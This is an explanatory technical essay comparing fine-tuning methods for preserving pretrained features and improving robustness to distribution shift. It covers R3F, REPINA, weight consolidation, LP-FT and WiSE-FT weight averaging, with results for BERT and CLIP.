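In the two-input example, smoothness training makes the problem worse. Perturbing the inputs penalises the weights on both x₁ and x₂. Fitting the training data requires a weight of about 1 on x₁ but doesn't involve x₂, so the penalty pushes the weight on x₂ towards zero. FreeLB, SMART and R3F would all do this, though R3F's noise is so small that the effect would be tiny. A penalty on changes to the training inputs' representations, like REPINA's, would instead hold b₁ near 1. Then v would also have to end near 1, and the network would be right about x₂ as well.

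A real network shares its weights across many features, so smoothness might protect some useful knowledge. But the example shows that smoothness and preserving knowledge are different goals, and that pursuing smoothness can harm preservation.

### Measured loss of pre-trained features

Aghajanyan and colleagues' probing experiments favoured R3F and R4F, but Razdaibiedina and colleagues got a different result for R3F with BERT-large. They fine-tuned the model on one of eight tasks, froze it, and trained a linear classifier for each of 12 other tasks. The table gives the average score over all eight starting tasks.

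| Fine-tuning method | Probe score |
|---|---|
| R3F | 38.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4 |
| Random embedding noise, no penalty | 41.7 |
| Weight consolidation | 43.2 |
| Resetting the top layers before fine-tuning | 44.0 |
| REPINA, two versions | 47.1 and 48.1 |

Weight consolidation penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pre-trained weights. Weight consolidation and REPINA are the only methods in the table whose loss uses the pre-trained model, and both did better than R3F, which scored below ordinary fine-tuning for five of the eight starting tasks.

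The reset's success is harder to explain, because it discards part of the pre-trained model and still beat weight consolidation. Perhaps the top layers are too specialised for the pre-training task to be useful for other tasks. R3F may preserve features better when the updates are smaller, and the shared learning rate of 0.00002 was two to four times the rates in Aghajanyan and colleagues' GLUE experiments.

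Razdaibiedina and colleagues also measured how widely the representations spread out, using the geometric mean of the five largest eigenvalues of the representations' inner-product matrix. A higher value means the representations vary in more directions. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 396, R3F 397, weight consolidation 484 and the stricter version of REPINA 584. This measure needs no labelled data, but it also rises if every representation just gets longer, so it is best read together with the probes.

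Preserving features could also protect a model from errors in its training data. When the researchers changed 10% of the training labels to wrong ones, average performance over 13 tasks was 58.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, 72.2 with weight consolidation and 78.1 with the stricter version of REPINA. R3F, which uses a smoothness penalty, scored 52.4, lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

REPINA was also tested under natural shift, on four pairs of review datasets with 200 training examples per class. The test did not include R3F.

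| Training data → new source | ID: ordinary → REPINA | OOD: ordinary → REPINA |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 92.1 → 92.1 | 87.8 → 88.9 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.1 → 92.1 | 87.1 → 87.8 |
| Yelp → Amazon | 60.7 → 60.8 | 28.9 → 29.3 |
| Amazon → Yelp | 39.4 → 41.5 | 49.7 → 50.8 |

Relative robustness is positive in all four cases. The first pair gives the best hint of effective robustness, since OOD performance rose by 1.1 points while ID performance didn't change, but the reported spreads are 0.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5 for REPINA. In the second and fourth pairs, ID performance improved by more than OOD performance. The gains are about the size of those Yi and colleagues found with adversarial fine-tuning, so preserving representations this way hasn't clearly done better on sentiment.

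### Linear probing before fine-tuning

If an untrained output layer causes the distortion, training that layer first should reduce it. Kumar and colleagues' method, LP-FT, trains the output layer on the frozen network (linear probing), then fine-tunes the whole network. In the two-input example, linear probing finds v = 1, which leaves no error to correct, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features.

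Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) changed the features of the animal photographs 17 to 19 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its average accuracy was 85.7% on in-distribution data, compared with 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 68.9% on the ten shifts, compared with 59.3%.

The table shows the results for CLIP on ImageNet and four of the shifts. The individual OOD scores for LP-FT come from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023).

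| Test set | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 81.7% | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% | 49.1% |

Fine-tuning and LP-FT have the same ID accuracy, so we can compare them without a baseline trend. LP-FT is about 8 points better on sketches and more than 20 points better on both renditions and ImageNet-A. These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. On ImageNetV2, which closely reproduces the original test set, LP-FT makes almost no difference.

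SQuAD models that select the answer from the passage also start with an untrained output layer, as do FreeLB and R3F models in the usual set-up. LP-FT would be easy to combine with FreeLB or R3F. The theory also fits the finding that GPT models stay more robust when they generate their answers as text, which requires no new layer. But generating answers also changes the form of the task, so this finding is only weak support for the theory.

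### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, restore robustness after fine-tuning instead of trying to prevent its loss. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a zero-shot model as usual, then averages the old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so using it takes no extra computation. The table shows accuracy for a large version of CLIP with α = 0.5.

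| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Here fine-tuning reduced accuracy itself on four of the five shifts, which is much clearer evidence that it erodes pre-trained knowledge than the fall in effective robustness among GPT models. An untrained output layer can't be the only cause, because fine-tuning started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

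Averaging raised mean OOD accuracy by 8.3 points over the fine-tuned model and ID accuracy by 0.6. On a logit-scaled trend with a slope of 1, that ID gain would correspond to an OOD gain of only about 1.1 points, so the averaged model has much higher effective robustness than the fine-tuned one. On six further shifts, including satellite images and animal photographs from new cameras, averaging raised OOD accuracy by between 1.7 and 23.2 points and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

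Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a useless network, so it is surprising that averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stays in a region where the points between the old and new weights also have high accuracy. If only the output layer changes, the explanation is simpler, because averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet. If the zero-shot model scores the right label 3 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores the wrong one 1 point above the right one, their average still puts the right label ahead by 1 point.

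Penalising distance from the zero-shot weights during fine-tuning, much as weight consolidation does, did not match the results of averaging, so adding such a penalty to R3F might not be enough. A moving average of the parameters during training did match those results. SMART already computes a moving average, but uses it only for the proximal term and returns the latest parameters. Anyone using SMART could test the averaged parameters on new sources with almost no extra work.

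The learning rate also has a large effect on accuracy under shift. Over ten passes through ImageNet, rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ID accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. If language models behave like CLIP, FreeLB's lower learning rate in the question answering study could easily have outweighed any effect of the perturbations.

### Applying these methods to language models

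Wortsman and colleagues tested WiSE-FT only on image classifiers, though they expected their findings to extend to language. The method also needs a model that can already do the task, and BERT can't mark answers in a passage until someone trains an output layer. For image models with the same problem, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear-probed model with an LP-FT one. This could also work for BERT, though frozen features may give a poor first model for a task as demanding as finding the exact boundaries of an answer.

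GPT models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune a model to generate SQuAD answers, average it with its zero-shot version, and compare the result with copies fine-tuned normally, with FreeLB, and with R3F. If only the averaged model rose above the trend, the loss of pre-trained knowledge would become a much more convincing explanation for why FreeLB and R3F fail. If the averaged model did no better, the findings on CLIP probably wouldn't apply to question answering.

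Averaging could also be applied to the FreeLB and R3F copies, but it might not work. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* found that an α near 0.5 was no longer close to the best choice for its fine-tuning method. The paper suggests that the method may move the weights out of the region where averaging works well.

### What the pre-training data contribute

Preserving pre-trained knowledge helps only if that knowledge is relevant to the new source. Wortsman and colleagues see the robustness of CLIP and similar models as a sign that pre-training on large, varied datasets is promising. However, comparing CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because CLIP also had far more data and learned from captions. Captions aren't essential for averaging to help, since a model pre-trained on JFT, a very large set of labelled photographs,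 gained 2.2 points under shift with α = 0.8.

Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that pre-training has produced features useful for both the ID and the OOD data, which is more likely if the pre-training data was varied enough to cover both. With features from MoCo-v1, an older and weaker pre-training method, fine-tuning could beat linear probing on shifted data. This supports the idea that good features are worth preserving, but it doesn't show whether varied data helps, because the comparison changes the pre-training method instead.

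The evidence for question answering is ambiguous. Awadalla and colleagues tested models pre-trained on different collections of text, and after full fine-tuning the models followed the same trend. Either the differences between the collections didn't affect robustness, or they did and fine-tuning removed the effect. To find out which, researchers would need to take models with the same architecture and amount of pre-training text, some trained on one source and some on many, and test them before and after fine-tuning.

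BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, so it may have learned little about the language of product reviews before fine-tuning. Even a method that preserved everything BERT had learned might not improve its score on the Amazon questions much.
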